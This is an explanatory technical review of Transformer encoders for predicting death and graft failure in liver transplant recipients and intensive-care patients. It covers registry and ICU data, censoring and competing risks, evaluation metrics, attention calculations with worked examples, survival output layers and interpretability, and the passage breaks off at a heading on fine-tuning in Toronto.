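# Transformers for predicting death in transplant and intensive-care patients: the evidence and its reliability

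## What is predicted, from which records, and how success is measured

A mortality prediction model uses the hospital data available at a given moment to estimate the probability that a patient will die within a stated period, such as 90 days, five years or the rest of the hospital stay. Intensive-care doctors have used such models since the 1980s, mostly as point scores that staff can add up from blood tests and vital signs. More recently, researchers have tried Transformer encoders, neural networks that compare all the entries in a patient's record with one another and summarise them. They hope that the course of an illness over hours or months contains information that a single set of measurements misses. Transplant recipients and intensive-care patients suit this approach because hospitals measure both groups repeatedly and both face a substantial risk of death.

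### Who uses the estimate

In the United States, the national transplant network, OPTN, ranks adults waiting for a donor liver largely by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates their risk of dying on the waiting list within 90 days. *Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022), presented to the network's board, explains that the score runs from 6 to 40 and at that time used four blood results: creatinine, bilirubin, sodium and INR, a measure of clotting. Women tend to have less muscle than men, and so less creatinine in the blood at the same level of kidney function, which lowered their scores by 1 to 2.4 points compared with men's. A revision called MELD 3.0 adds sex and albumin to reduce this gap. The United States launched it in 2023, according to *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* (Putri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), while Germany moved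 to a different revision in March 2025.

Gao, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Long-Term Allograft Survival in Liver Transplant Recipients* that physicians judge long-term risk after a liver transplant case by case, from experience. A reliable estimate at each clinic visit could help them decide whom to see sooner and whose treatment to change. Some models predict death, and others predict graft failure, in which the transplanted organ stops working. These outcomes are distinct because a recipient can lose a graft and survive with a second transplant, or die of something else with a healthy liver.

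The established use of mortality prediction in intensive care is administrative. *Mortality prediction in intensive care units including premorbid functional status improved performance* (Moser, Reinikainen and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, benchmarking, quality assurance and health economics as the main applications of mortality scores. In benchmarking, a unit compares its deaths with the number expected from how ill its patients were on arrival. Warning staff that a patient is deteriorating is a more demanding use. In a remote monitoring programme, staff at a distant centre watch patients in many hospitals and alert the local team when someone deteriorates. A risk estimate that changed from hour to hour could help them decide whom to watch most closely. Triage, the decision about who gets a scarce bed, is harder still because it comes at or before admission, when the record contains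 the least information.

### Two kinds of record

Transplant studies often use registry data. The largest registry in the United States is the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), from which Gao and colleagues took data on 82,959 adult liver recipients. Transplant centres fill in a form at six months, at one year and then annually, until the graft fails, the patient dies or the centre loses contact. According to OPTN's *Liver Transplant Recipient Follow Up 6 Month -5 Year (TRF)*, centres should report the laboratory values closest to the end of each period, though some values, including INR, are optional. The registry therefore holds six sets of results for a recipient who reaches the fifth anniversary, however many blood tests the clinic ran. Centres report on kidney recipients on the same schedule.

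A hospital's own transplant records can include much more frequent visits. The University Health Network (UHN) in Toronto, whose liver patients are used to test models trained on SRTR, screens recipients often at first and then sees them every one to three months. A model trained on yearly visits is therefore tested on records with different spacing, even if the patients are equally ill.

Intensive care produces far more data over a far shorter time. Researchers often use two public databases. MIMIC-IV covers one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 and contains 73,181 intensive-care stays, of which 11.6% ended in death in hospital (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). The eICU database contains 200,859 stays from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, with a hospital death rate of about 9%. Its nurse-charted observations are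 usually hourly, while its bedside monitor data consist of a median value every five minutes. Patients with any heart-rate data have an average of 759 heart-rate readings, or about 63 hours' worth (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*).

Laboratory tests are recorded only when a doctor orders them, so their timing can reflect how worried the doctor was. Gaps in the record can also come from the hospital's software. Only 152 of the 208 eICU hospitals have any entries for continuous drug infusions, and roughly nine in ten have none for microbiology. A model that treats an empty field as a sign of health may therefore pick up differences in hospital software rather than in patients' health.

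### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a liver recipient moves abroad after her two-year visit, a researcher who wants to predict five-year survival knows only that she lived for at least two years. Her follow-up is censored at two years. Leaving her out would discard those two years of data, and counting her as a five-year survivor would assume an outcome nobody observed. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for such problems, counts her among the patients at risk for two years and then removes her. This works if the patients who drop out resemble those who stay, which is doubtful when the sickest are the most likely to stop coming.

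Registry patients are usually censored. Gao and colleagues had 5,259 recorded graft failures in the SRTR group and treated the other 93.7% of recipients as censored, either because they left follow-up or because their graft was still working when the data ended.

A man's new liver may work well until he dies of a heart attack in the third year. His death is a competing event because the graft can no longer fail. His centre marks the graft as functioning on the US form. Most of the models in Gao and colleagues' comparison then treat him like the woman who moved abroad, as if his liver might still fail later. One model, a neural network called DeepHit, instead models the competing deaths separately. How a model handles these deaths matters most for predicted probabilities. Where many patients die of other causes, ignoring those deaths inflates the predicted chance of graft failure. This problem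 doesn't arise if the outcome is death from any cause.

Intensive-care models usually predict death in hospital. This outcome is rarely unknown, because nearly every stay ends in a recorded death or discharge, but a patient who goes home to die counts as a survivor. MIMIC-IV also includes later deaths, but only up to one year after the last discharge.

### Existing scores and rival models

Any new model has to improve on what hospitals already use. Besides MELD, three intensive-care scores appear throughout the literature:

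- SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, stress that its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death, although higher scores do go with higher mortality.
- SAPS II (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) combines age, type of admission and physiological measurements into points, which a formula converts into a probability of death in hospital.
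- APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) uses data from the first 24 hours in intensive care. Version II adds up 12 physiological measurements, age and chronic illness, and version IV estimates the probability of death by logistic regression, a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability.

APACHE IV gives no prediction for certain transplant patients. Severity scores like it are also hard to compare fairly with Transformers because they use little of the patient's record. If a Transformer uses two days of monitoring data and outperforms a score based on the first day, the extra data may explain the gain. Comparing the Transformer with other models trained on the same patients and measurements is more informative.

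Cox regression, the oldest of these alternatives, models the hazard, or the death rate among patients still alive, as h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where h₀(t) is a baseline that all patients share, each x is a measurement and each β is its learned weight. A doctor can read the weights directly. Gradient boosting, in programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Researchers usually feed it summary values, such as the lowest blood pressure of the day. Recurrent models are neural networks that read a record one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps.

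The models being compared also differ in how much of a patient's history they use. In Gao and colleagues' study, the Cox model predicted from the latest visit alone, whereas the recurrent model and the Transformer used all visits up to that point. Better predictions from those two would suggest that earlier visits add useful information.

### Ranking patients

The most common measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reported AUROCs of 0.88 for the original MELD and 0.93 for MELD 3.0 in predicting death within 90 days on the waiting list, among 619 candidates in Toronto and Valencia.

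The concordance index extends the idea to incomplete follow-up. It uses only pairs of patients where it is known who had the event first. If one recipient's graft failed in year two and another recipient was still well in year four, the first should have had the higher predicted risk. If the second had instead left follow-up in year one, the order would be unknown and the index would exclude the pair. The standard version, Harrell's, pools the whole follow-up period. Gao and colleagues mainly report a time-dependent version, which fixes the moment of prediction and the window after it, for example the five years after the second anniversary of the transplant. They average it over four starting points, from six months to five years after transplant, and four windows, from one to seven years.

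Intensive-care studies often add the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. A model that does no better than chance has an AUPRC close to the death rate, so values from hospitals with different death rates are not comparable. Some researchers prefer the AUPRC when deaths are rare because they think AUROC then makes a model look better than it is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject that argument. They say that AUROC correctly measures ranking at any death rate, and that the AUPRC ignores survivors whom the model correctly does not flag.

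### Getting the probabilities right

Ranking measures depend only on the order of the predicted risks. The table shows ten invented patients, three of whom die. Model B's risks are model A's divided by ten.

| Patient | Outcome | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 80% | 8% |
| 2 | Died | 70% | 7% |
| 3 | Survived | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | Died | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | Survived | 20% | 2% |
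| 6 | Survived | 18% | 1.8% |
| 7 | Survived | 12% | 1.2% |
| 8 | Survived | 10% | 1% |
| 9 | Survived | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | Survived | 4% | 0.4% |

Three deaths and seven survivors make 21 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Both models order every pair correctly except patients 3 and 4, so both have an AUROC of 0.95. But model A's risks add up to 3 expected deaths, which matches what happened, while model B's add up to 0.3. If a ward reviewed every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more, it would review five patients using model A, including all three who died, and none using model B.

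Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed death rates: among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should die. Statisticians summarise it by fitting a line on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The calibration slope is b, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for the patients at most risk and too low for those at least risk. To get the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. The intercept is ideally 0. A positive value means the model underestimates risk on average, as model B would.

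The AUROC and the calibration slope are both necessary. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its AUROC was 0.81 and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction, but its slope was 0.72 because it overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%. Riley and colleagues therefore ask for a calibration plot, which shows observed against predicted risk, alongside the summary figures.

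The Brier score measures ranking and calibration together. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survivor, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.10 and model B 0.27. Giving all ten patients the same 30% risk would score 0.21, which makes model B worse than no model. This reference value is d × (1 − d), where d is the death rate, so it differs between groups of patients. In MIMIC-IV, where mortality is 11.6%, it is 0.10. A score of 0.10 is therefore good for these ten patients, but in MIMIC-IV it is about what a model would get by giving every patient the average risk.

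The last measure, net benefit, scores the decisions made using a model. Acting at a predicted risk of 20% implies that staff will accept up to four false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm subtracts a quarter of what a true one adds. Model A gives three true alarms and two false ones among ten patients, so its net benefit is (3 − 2 × ¼) / 10 = 0.25. Reviewing every patient scores 0.125, and model B scores 0.

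Models can also rank real hospital patients well but give inaccurate probabilities of death. Moser and colleagues applied the original SAPS II to 61,224 intensive-care patients in Finland, Estonia and Switzerland. Its AUROC was 0.86, close to the 0.89 of their new model, but its calibration was poor. Analysts can often correct such errors by adjusting the predicted probabilities to local death rates, which doesn't change the ranking.

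### Where the test patients come from

All of these measures depend on who the test patients are. Internal validation uses held-out patients from the same source as the training data. Gao and colleagues, for example, split the SRTR recipients at random into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) criticize random splits because, in small datasets, they leave too few patients to build and evaluate the model. They add that the test set is not independent, since it shares the same hospitals, laboratories and habits of care with the training set. They recommend methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, in which each portion of the patients serves in turn as the test set.

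Temporal validation uses patients from a later period in the same setting, and can show whether changes in treatment have made a model out of date. External validation here means testing a model on patients from other hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues also count a later period as external, but it is useful to separate the two tests because next year's patients at the same hospital will still have their samples tested by the same laboratory and their data entered in the same record system.

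External tests differ in what researchers do to the model beforehand. In direct transfer, they apply the model unchanged, which is what Riley and colleagues mean by external validation. Gao and colleagues set aside the 3,356 Toronto recipients until training was over, then tested the models on them without changing anything. However, they had to restrict the models to six common blood tests beforehand because the two datasets shared few other variables.

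Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on data from the new hospital, then testing it on other patients there. A good result shows that the model can adapt when the hospital has enough records, including enough deaths, to train on. It does not show how well the unchanged model would perform at a smaller hospital.

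## How a transformer encoder turns a record into a risk of death

A transformer encoder first converts each entry in a patient's record into a vector, a list of numbers. It then compares the entries with one another to update their vectors. Finally, it combines the vectors into a single summary and converts that summary into a probability of death. Training adjusts the numerical weights used in each step so that the predicted risks fit the training patients' outcomes as closely as possible.

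*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. In the original version, an encoder processes the input sentence and a decoder produces the translation word by word. Mortality models usually need only the encoder because their output is one risk or a short list of risks.

### Turning entries into vectors

Developers first have to decide what counts as an entry. The simplest choice is a whole visit. The model multiplies the list of all that day's blood results by learned weights to get one vector, called an embedding. Ries and Seth (2025) object that this merges the measurements too early for the model to learn how they influence one another over time, and cite a 2024 Transformer by Oliver and colleagues as an example. Their model, TraCeR, keeps a separate vector for each measurement in each time interval. It alternates between comparing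 values of the same measurement at different times and comparing different measurements at the same time.

Another option is to treat every single measurement as an entry. Tipirneni and Reddy (2021), in *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series*, do this in their intensive-care model, STraTS. A lactate of 4.1 taken six hours after admission becomes the triplet (6 hours, lactate, 4.1), and its vector is a sum of three parts:

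e = e(variable) + e(value) + e(time)

The variable's part comes from a lookup table with one learned vector for lactate, one for heart rate and so on. A table can't list every possible number, so a small neural network converts the value into a vector, and another does the same for the time. Both compute U tanh(Wx + b), where x is the number and U, W and b are learned, so similar lactate results get similar vectors. Tipirneni and Reddy first rescale each variable to the same average and spread, so one network can handle both platelet counts in the hundreds and lactate in single digits.

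Using triplets avoids the need to estimate many missing values. In MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database, STraTS uses 129 variables from the first 24 hours. An hourly grid would have 3,096 cells per patient, but the average patient had only 401 measurements, so a model that needs a full grid has to fill most of it with estimates.

Diagnoses are easier to embed because they come from a fixed list. Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) trained BEHRT, a Transformer, on the diagnoses of 1.6 million British patients, using 301 disease codes. They treated each code like a word and each visit like a sentence. They represented each code as the sum of four vectors, which stand for the code itself, the patient's age, the place in the sequence, and a label that helps separate one visit from the next. BEHRT predicts future diagnoses, not deaths, and its input contains no laboratory results.

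That omission would matter in intensive care, where almost everyone has a potassium test and the useful information is in the result. In *Multi-Task Prediction of Clinical Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit*, Shickel, Tighe and colleagues (2021) therefore combine the name of each measurement with its current value and eight features of earlier results, such as their minimum and the time since the last one. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the numbers.

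To use doctors' and nurses' notes, a system needs a language model, which splits the text into words or fragments and gives each a vector. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) describes a system that processes notes with a Transformer called ClinicalModernBERT and vital signs with a recurrent model, then combines the two. Phrases such as "poor prognosis" raised the predicted risk, while "transfer to step-down", meaning a move to a less intensive ward, lowered it. Such a system therefore relies partly on the staff's own opinion of the patient.

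### Encoding irregular time

Attention, the comparison step, ignores order, so shuffling a patient's visits would not change the comparison unless the vectors contained information about time. Vaswani and colleagues solved this problem for sentences by adding to each word's vector another vector that encodes the word's position, using sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths.

Position is a poor substitute for time in a medical record. A transplant recipient seen at six months, one year and two years has visits in positions 1, 2 and 3, as if they were evenly spaced. Zhang, Zhao and Xu (2024), in *TransformerLSR*, who modelled clinic visits after kidney transplants, put the actual time t into the wave formula instead:

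sin(t / 10000^(s/d)) for even s, and cos(t / 10000^((s−1)/d)) for odd s

Here d is the length of the time vector and s is the position within it. The short waves distinguish times that are close together, and the long ones times that are far apart.

Shickel and colleagues encode both the order and the time of measurements. Measurements taken 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 hours after admission get positions 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so simultaneous results share a position. Each entry also includes the hours since admission. BEHRT uses the patient's age at each diagnosis to represent time.

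### Comparing three visits

Take an invented liver recipient with visits at six months, one year and two years, whose blood tests have recently worsened. The model multiplies each visit's vector by three sets of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. (The "value" here is a vector, not a laboratory result.) Multiplying one visit's query by another visit's key, number by number, and adding up the products gives a score for how much the second visit should count in updating the first. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of all visits stacked into Q, K and V:

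Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In this formula, d is the number of entries in each query and key. Suppose d is 4, and the query of the two-year visit gives products of 0, 2 and 4 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score, which gives 1, 2.72 and 7.39. It then divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The resulting weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the value vectors.

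| Visit | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0.09 | (0.2, 1.0) | (0.02, 0.09) |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.12, 0.15) |
| 2 years | 2 | 0.67 | (2.0, 0.2) | (1.33, 0.13) |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | (1.47, 0.37) |

Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, the weights in this example would be 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. Vectors with more entries tend to produce larger dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these would push the softmax into a range where its output barely changes when its inputs do, so that training could hardly improve the weights.

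The other two visits get new vectors in the same way and at the same time. A real model runs several such comparisons in parallel. These are called heads, and each has its own learned weights, so one head can draw mostly on recent entries while another draws mostly on, for example, earlier results of the same test. A small neural network then processes each vector, and the next layer repeats the whole procedure. STraTS has two layers, and Shickel and colleagues' model has eight.

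### From summary to risk

The model now has one vector per entry and reduces these to a single summary vector, a step called pooling. The simplest method takes the vector of the latest visit, which here is (1.47, 0.37). BEHRT-type models can instead place an extra entry at the start of the record and use its final vector, which contains information from all the other entries. Shickel and colleagues add seven such entries, one for each outcome they predict. STraTS and TraCeR learn an additional set of attention weights just for pooling.

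For a yes-or-no outcome, the output layer multiplies the summary by learned weights, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. With weights of 1.2 and −0.8 and a constant of −3:

x = 1.2 × 1.47 − 0.8 × 0.37 − 3 = −1.53, which gives a risk of 18%

If the model had averaged the three visits, the summary would have been (0.9, 0.6) and the estimated risk 8%. The attention weights more than double that estimate because they emphasise the visit with the worst results.

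### Masking

Masking excludes an entry by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. If the results from the one-year visit are missing, the remaining weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the risk rises from 18% to 25%, even though the patient is no sicker. Masking avoids the need for a made-up result, but it can't recover the information that the real one would have provided.

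Zhang and colleagues mask only the missing measurements and keep the rest of the visit. TraCeR instead replaces a missing value with a learned "missing" vector, multiplied by e^(−γδ), where δ is the time since the last real measurement and γ is a learned rate for that variable. The absence of a test can therefore influence the prediction. Triplet models have no gaps to fill, but the absence of a test can still influence their predictions because the list of entries shows which tests the doctors ordered.

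Models that update their prediction during a stay also need a mask that hides later entries from each prediction. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, trained a Transformer to predict circulatory failure every five minutes for up to seven days. They applied the mask at each of the 2,016 steps, so a prediction made at nine o'clock uses nothing recorded after nine. A model that makes one prediction at the end of the available record doesn't need this mask and can use later entries to interpret earlier ones.

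### The same visits in an LSTM

The LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used recurrent model, updates its memory c at each visit t:

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The model computes the new content g_t and the three gates f, i and o from the current visit and the previous output h_(t−1). Each gate's values lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i sets how much new content is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the output. After the last visit, h_t goes to an output layer like the one above.

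The six-month visit can affect the result only through the memory, which the forget gate multiplies at each of the two later visits. If f is 0.37 at each visit and i is 1, the new content from the three visits counts in the ratio 0.14 : 0.37 : 1. These are shares of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 of the total, the same as the attention weights. When there are three visits and the later ones matter more, an LSTM can do much the same calculation as a Transformer.

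Long records are harder for an LSTM. Intensive-care stays in Shickel and colleagues' data averaged 1,996 entries. Even with a forget gate of 0.99, an LSTM would keep only about two billionths of the first entry's contribution after that many updates. It can learn to hold the gate closer to 1 for information worth keeping, but the training signal tends to fade on its way back through thousands of steps. Li and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason for choosing a Transformer. Attention connects any two entries in one step, however many lie between them, so a drop in blood pressure on the first night can directly affect the vector of a kidney test three days later.

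There is some evidence that attention improves predictions from clinical notes. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, predicted death within a year from intensive-care notes averaging about 3,900 words and symbols per patient. An LSTM had an AUROC of 0.74, and adding a simple attention layer raised it to 0.83. However, logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82, so the attention layer mostly made up for a weakness of the LSTM.

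The ability to handle irregular timing is a smaller advantage for Transformers than it may seem. A plain LSTM, a type of recurrent model, applies the same update whether an hour or a year has passed, so researchers often convert records to hourly steps first. But they can also give a recurrent model the elapsed time as an input, or make its memory fade more over longer gaps.

The number of comparisons in attention also grows with the square of the number of entries. A record with 1,996 entries needs about four million comparisons per head in each layer. Shickel and colleagues reduced this by comparing most entries only with their neighbours in a window of 128, while still comparing the entries used for prediction with the whole stay. Their model therefore doesn't compare some distant measurements directly.

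### Why yearly visits offer less

In a transplant registry with yearly forms, attention has far fewer pairs of visits to compare. Six visits make 15 pairs, and ten make 45. An LSTM can carry information from the first of ten visits to the last, since that takes only nine updates. The visits are mostly evenly spaced, and the record omits what happened between them, whichever model is used. An LSTM processes visits in order by design, but a Transformer has to learn from the data how to use its time vectors, which can be a disadvantage when there are few events to learn from.

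Ries and Seth got mixed results when they tested TraCeR on short records. In a MIMIC-III dataset with eight time intervals, they used about five intervals of history to predict which of five conditions a patient would have first. For four of the five conditions, at least one model that used only a single snapshot of the patient ranked patients better than TraCeR did. Ries and Seth suggest that the latest measurements held most of the useful information.

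The second dataset covered 312 people with primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease, with about ten three-month intervals of history each. TraCeR's concordance index for death was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for a recurrent model and 0.66 for the best snapshot model, so earlier visits clearly helped. Attention's contribution is less clear, because TraCeR and the recurrent model also have different output layers, and only 140 patients died. Removing TraCeR's alternating attention across times and measurements lowered the index only to 0.88.

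### Output layers for survival

The sigmoid layer above predicts death within one fixed period, so training it requires patients whose outcome at the end of that period is known. To include censored patients, developers can divide the future into intervals and predict a hazard for each one, which is the probability that the event happens in that interval if it hasn't happened before:

h_j = P(event in interval j | no event before interval j)

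S_j = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_j)

S_j is the probability of reaching the end of interval j without the event. If a recipient's hazard of graft failure is 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, S₂ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the risk of graft failure within two years is 28%. A patient censored at the end of the first year still contributes to training, but only through that year's hazard.

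This calculation assumes that nobody dies with a working graft. A model with cause-specific hazards has one hazard for each type of event k. *SurvLatent ODE* (2022), which describes a model for blood clots in cancer patients, defines these hazards in the same way as Ries and Seth do. In TraCeR, the network produces a score f for each interval and event, and converts the scores as follows:

λ_j^k = exp(f_jk) / (1 + Σ_m exp(f_jm))

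S_j = S_(j−1) × (1 − Σ_k λ_j^k), starting from S₀ = 1

F_j^k = F_(j−1)^k + S_(j−1) × λ_j^k, starting from F₀^k = 0

The sums over m and k cover all types of event. The first formula guarantees that the hazards in an interval add up to less than 1. F_j^k is the cumulative incidence, the probability that event k has happened by the end of interval j, before any other event. For an older recipient with a 20% hazard of dying with a working graft each year, the results are:

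| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of graft failure | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Hazard of death with a working graft | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Alive with a working graft at year's end | 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| Graft failure so far | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.24 |
| Death with a working graft so far | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.34 |

The probabilities of the three outcomes at the end of year two add up to 1. The risk of graft failure is 24%, compared with 28% when the calculation ignored competing deaths. The 34% risk of death covers only deaths before graft failure, so it understates the recipient's full risk. A model for death from any cause needs only one hazard per interval.

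DeepHit, the competing-risks model in Gao and colleagues' comparison, instead spreads a total probability of 1 over all intervals and events. Ries and Seth argue that hazards are a better training target for accurate probabilities, because the error in one interval doesn't depend on the predictions for later ones.

Hazards can also vary continuously over time. The decoder in Zhang and colleagues' model computes the hazard at any future time. The probability of survival to time t is exp(−∫h(u)du), integrated from the present to t. The model estimates the integral by averaging the hazard at randomly chosen times. Its endpoint combines death and a return to dialysis, so it predicts the risk of either event rather than of death alone.

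*ATLAS* (Nissen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hazard layer with a model that predicts a patient's next state of health, and runs it forward up to 10,000 times per patient. Each run ends in death, dropout or the end of follow-up, and the researchers calculate a survival curve from the runs as if they were a group of real patients. More runs make the curve smoother, but they don't correct a model that has learned the wrong probabilities. Once the models had some history to use, the error in the curves was 62% to 84% lower than that of the best conventional model. However, all the patients in the study were simulated, with at most seven possible states of health before death.

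### Pretraining on records without outcomes

Each stay gives a mortality model only one outcome to learn from. Pretraining provides more targets from the same records by first training the model to predict parts of the record itself. Li and colleagues selected 15% of the diagnosis codes at random and trained BEHRT to predict the original codes from the rest of the patient's history. They replaced most of the selected codes with a blank marker, swapped some for a random disease and left others unchanged. *ExBEHRT* (2023) describes a related model, Med-BERT, which is also pretrained to identify patients who have had a hospital stay of more than a week.

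For STraTS, the task is forecasting. The model takes the measurements up to a certain hour and predicts each variable over the next two hours. The training error counts only variables that staff actually measured in those two hours:

error = Σ_j m_j × (predicted_j − measured_j)²

Here m_j is 1 if variable j has a measurement and 0 if it doesn't. A single stay can provide up to 27 forecasting examples, and stays that don't qualify for the mortality task can provide them too. The researchers then replace the forecasting layer with a mortality layer and continue training on known outcomes.

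By that point the model has learned, for example, how lactate usually changes after blood pressure falls, and it needs data on deaths only to learn what such patterns mean for survival. Tipirneni and Reddy report that pretraining improved mortality prediction. However, pretraining may make the model less suitable for other hospitals, because it also learns when the original hospital's staff tend to order tests and how they code diagnoses.

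### What attention weights explain

Reading attention weights as a list of reasons for a prediction can be misleading. A weight shows how much of an entry's vector goes into the average, but not whether the entry raises or lowers the risk. Of the three visits, the one-year visit has 24% of the weight, but its value vector adds only 0.03 to x, the number that the sigmoid function turns into a risk. The two-year visit adds 1.49. The six-month visit has a positive weight but lowers x by 0.05.

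Different weights can also lead to the same prediction. Weights of 0.28, 0 and 0.72 would give this patient the same 18% risk, even though the one-year visit counts for nothing. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found many such cases in language models and concluded that standard attention weights should not serve as explanations. Jain and colleagues then repeated the tests on clinical notes. In one intensive-care example, they moved the attention to very different words and the output changed only from 0.694 to 0.699. For predicting death within a year, the weights also correlated only weakly with a measure of how strongly each word affected the output (rank correlation about 0.34).

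Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on how one defines an explanation. They also showed that the alternative weights, though possible, did poorly when tested in a simpler model. Their objection weakens the claim that attention is meaningless, but a high weight still doesn't prove that an entry caused the prediction. Both sides mainly tested recurrent models with a single attention layer. Transformers are harder to interpret because, after the first layer, each vector contains information from many entries.

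Combining attention with other information seems to work better. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV by deleting the inputs each method rated as important and measuring how far the prediction moved. It also checked whether the prediction changed little when the inputs rated as unimportant were deleted. One of the best methods multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. This method beat random selection in all six combinations of model and task where it could be applied. The study did not test attention weights on their own.

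Explanations of predictions that change over time can be unstable. Yadav and Subbian examined two patients already in circulatory failure and found that several common explanation methods highlighted very different inputs at two moments five minutes apart. Two patients are too few to show how common the problem is.

Tipirneni and Reddy also built a version of STraTS that is easier to interpret. Its output is a sum of positive or negative contributions, one from each measurement. This change lowered the AUROC on MIMIC-III only from 0.891 to 0.887. For an 85-year-old woman who died on her sixth day in intensive care, the model's estimate after the first day was a 94% risk of death, and her age and lactate results contributed most to it. These contributions show how the model arrived at 94%, but not whether lowering her lactate would have improved her chances.

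## Retrospective transplant studies and their gains over other models

Most tests of mortality models in transplant patients are retrospective. Researchers take records that a registry or hospital has already collected, train their models on some of the patients, and compare the predictions for the others with their actual outcomes. It is hard to work out why one model does better than another. Researchers can show that attention itself helps only if a Transformer outperforms another model, such as a recurrent model or boosted trees, that was given the same patient history.

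### Liver recipients at each follow-up visit

In 2021, Osvald Nitski and colleagues published a Transformer that estimates a liver recipient's risk of death from cardiovascular disease, infection, graft failure or cancer at every follow-up visit. According to *Who does the model learn from?*, a commentary on the study by Charpignon, Celi and Samuel (2021), the model was trained on 190 variables from 42,146 adults in SRTR who received a liver between 2002 and 2014. Its AUROC across the four causes was 0.804 for death within one year of a visit and 0.733 for death within five years. Lulic, Gornik and colleagues (2026) repeat these AUROCs in *Artificial Intelligence in Post-Liver Transplantation*, a review of 65 publications.

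The results by cause of death ranged from 0.695 for infection within five years to 0.859 for graft failure within one year. This difference is plausible because a failing liver usually shows up in routine blood tests, whereas an infection several years later may give no early warning.

Nitski and colleagues compared a Transformer with logistic regression and three other neural networks. *A Transformer-Based Deep Learning Approach for Fairly Predicting Post-Liver Transplant Risk Factors* (Li, Jiang and Zhang, 2023) lists these as a recurrent network, a temporal convolutional network (which applies the same small filter along the sequence of visits) and a multilayer perceptron (which has no special mechanism for sequences). The Transformer had the highest AUROC in both the US data and a second, Canadian dataset. However, the headline comparison is between deep learning and logistic regression.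 A gain over logistic regression doesn't show that attention helps, since a recurrent model can use earlier visits too. The ranking also doesn't show how large the Transformer's lead was.

The choice of recurrent model also affects performance. Lulic and colleagues' review describes another comparison in liver recipients. An LSTM with a weighting scheme had an AUROC of 0.798, an ordinary LSTM 0.761, a simpler recurrent network 0.736 and a temporal convolutional network 0.700. The review reports the 0.798 twice, once for graft survival and once for fibrosis (scarring of the liver), so it is unclear which outcome the figures refer to. The gap between the best and worst recurrent models was 0.06, so a Transformer could outperform a basic recurrent network but do worse than a well-designed one.

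### Fine-tuning in Toronto

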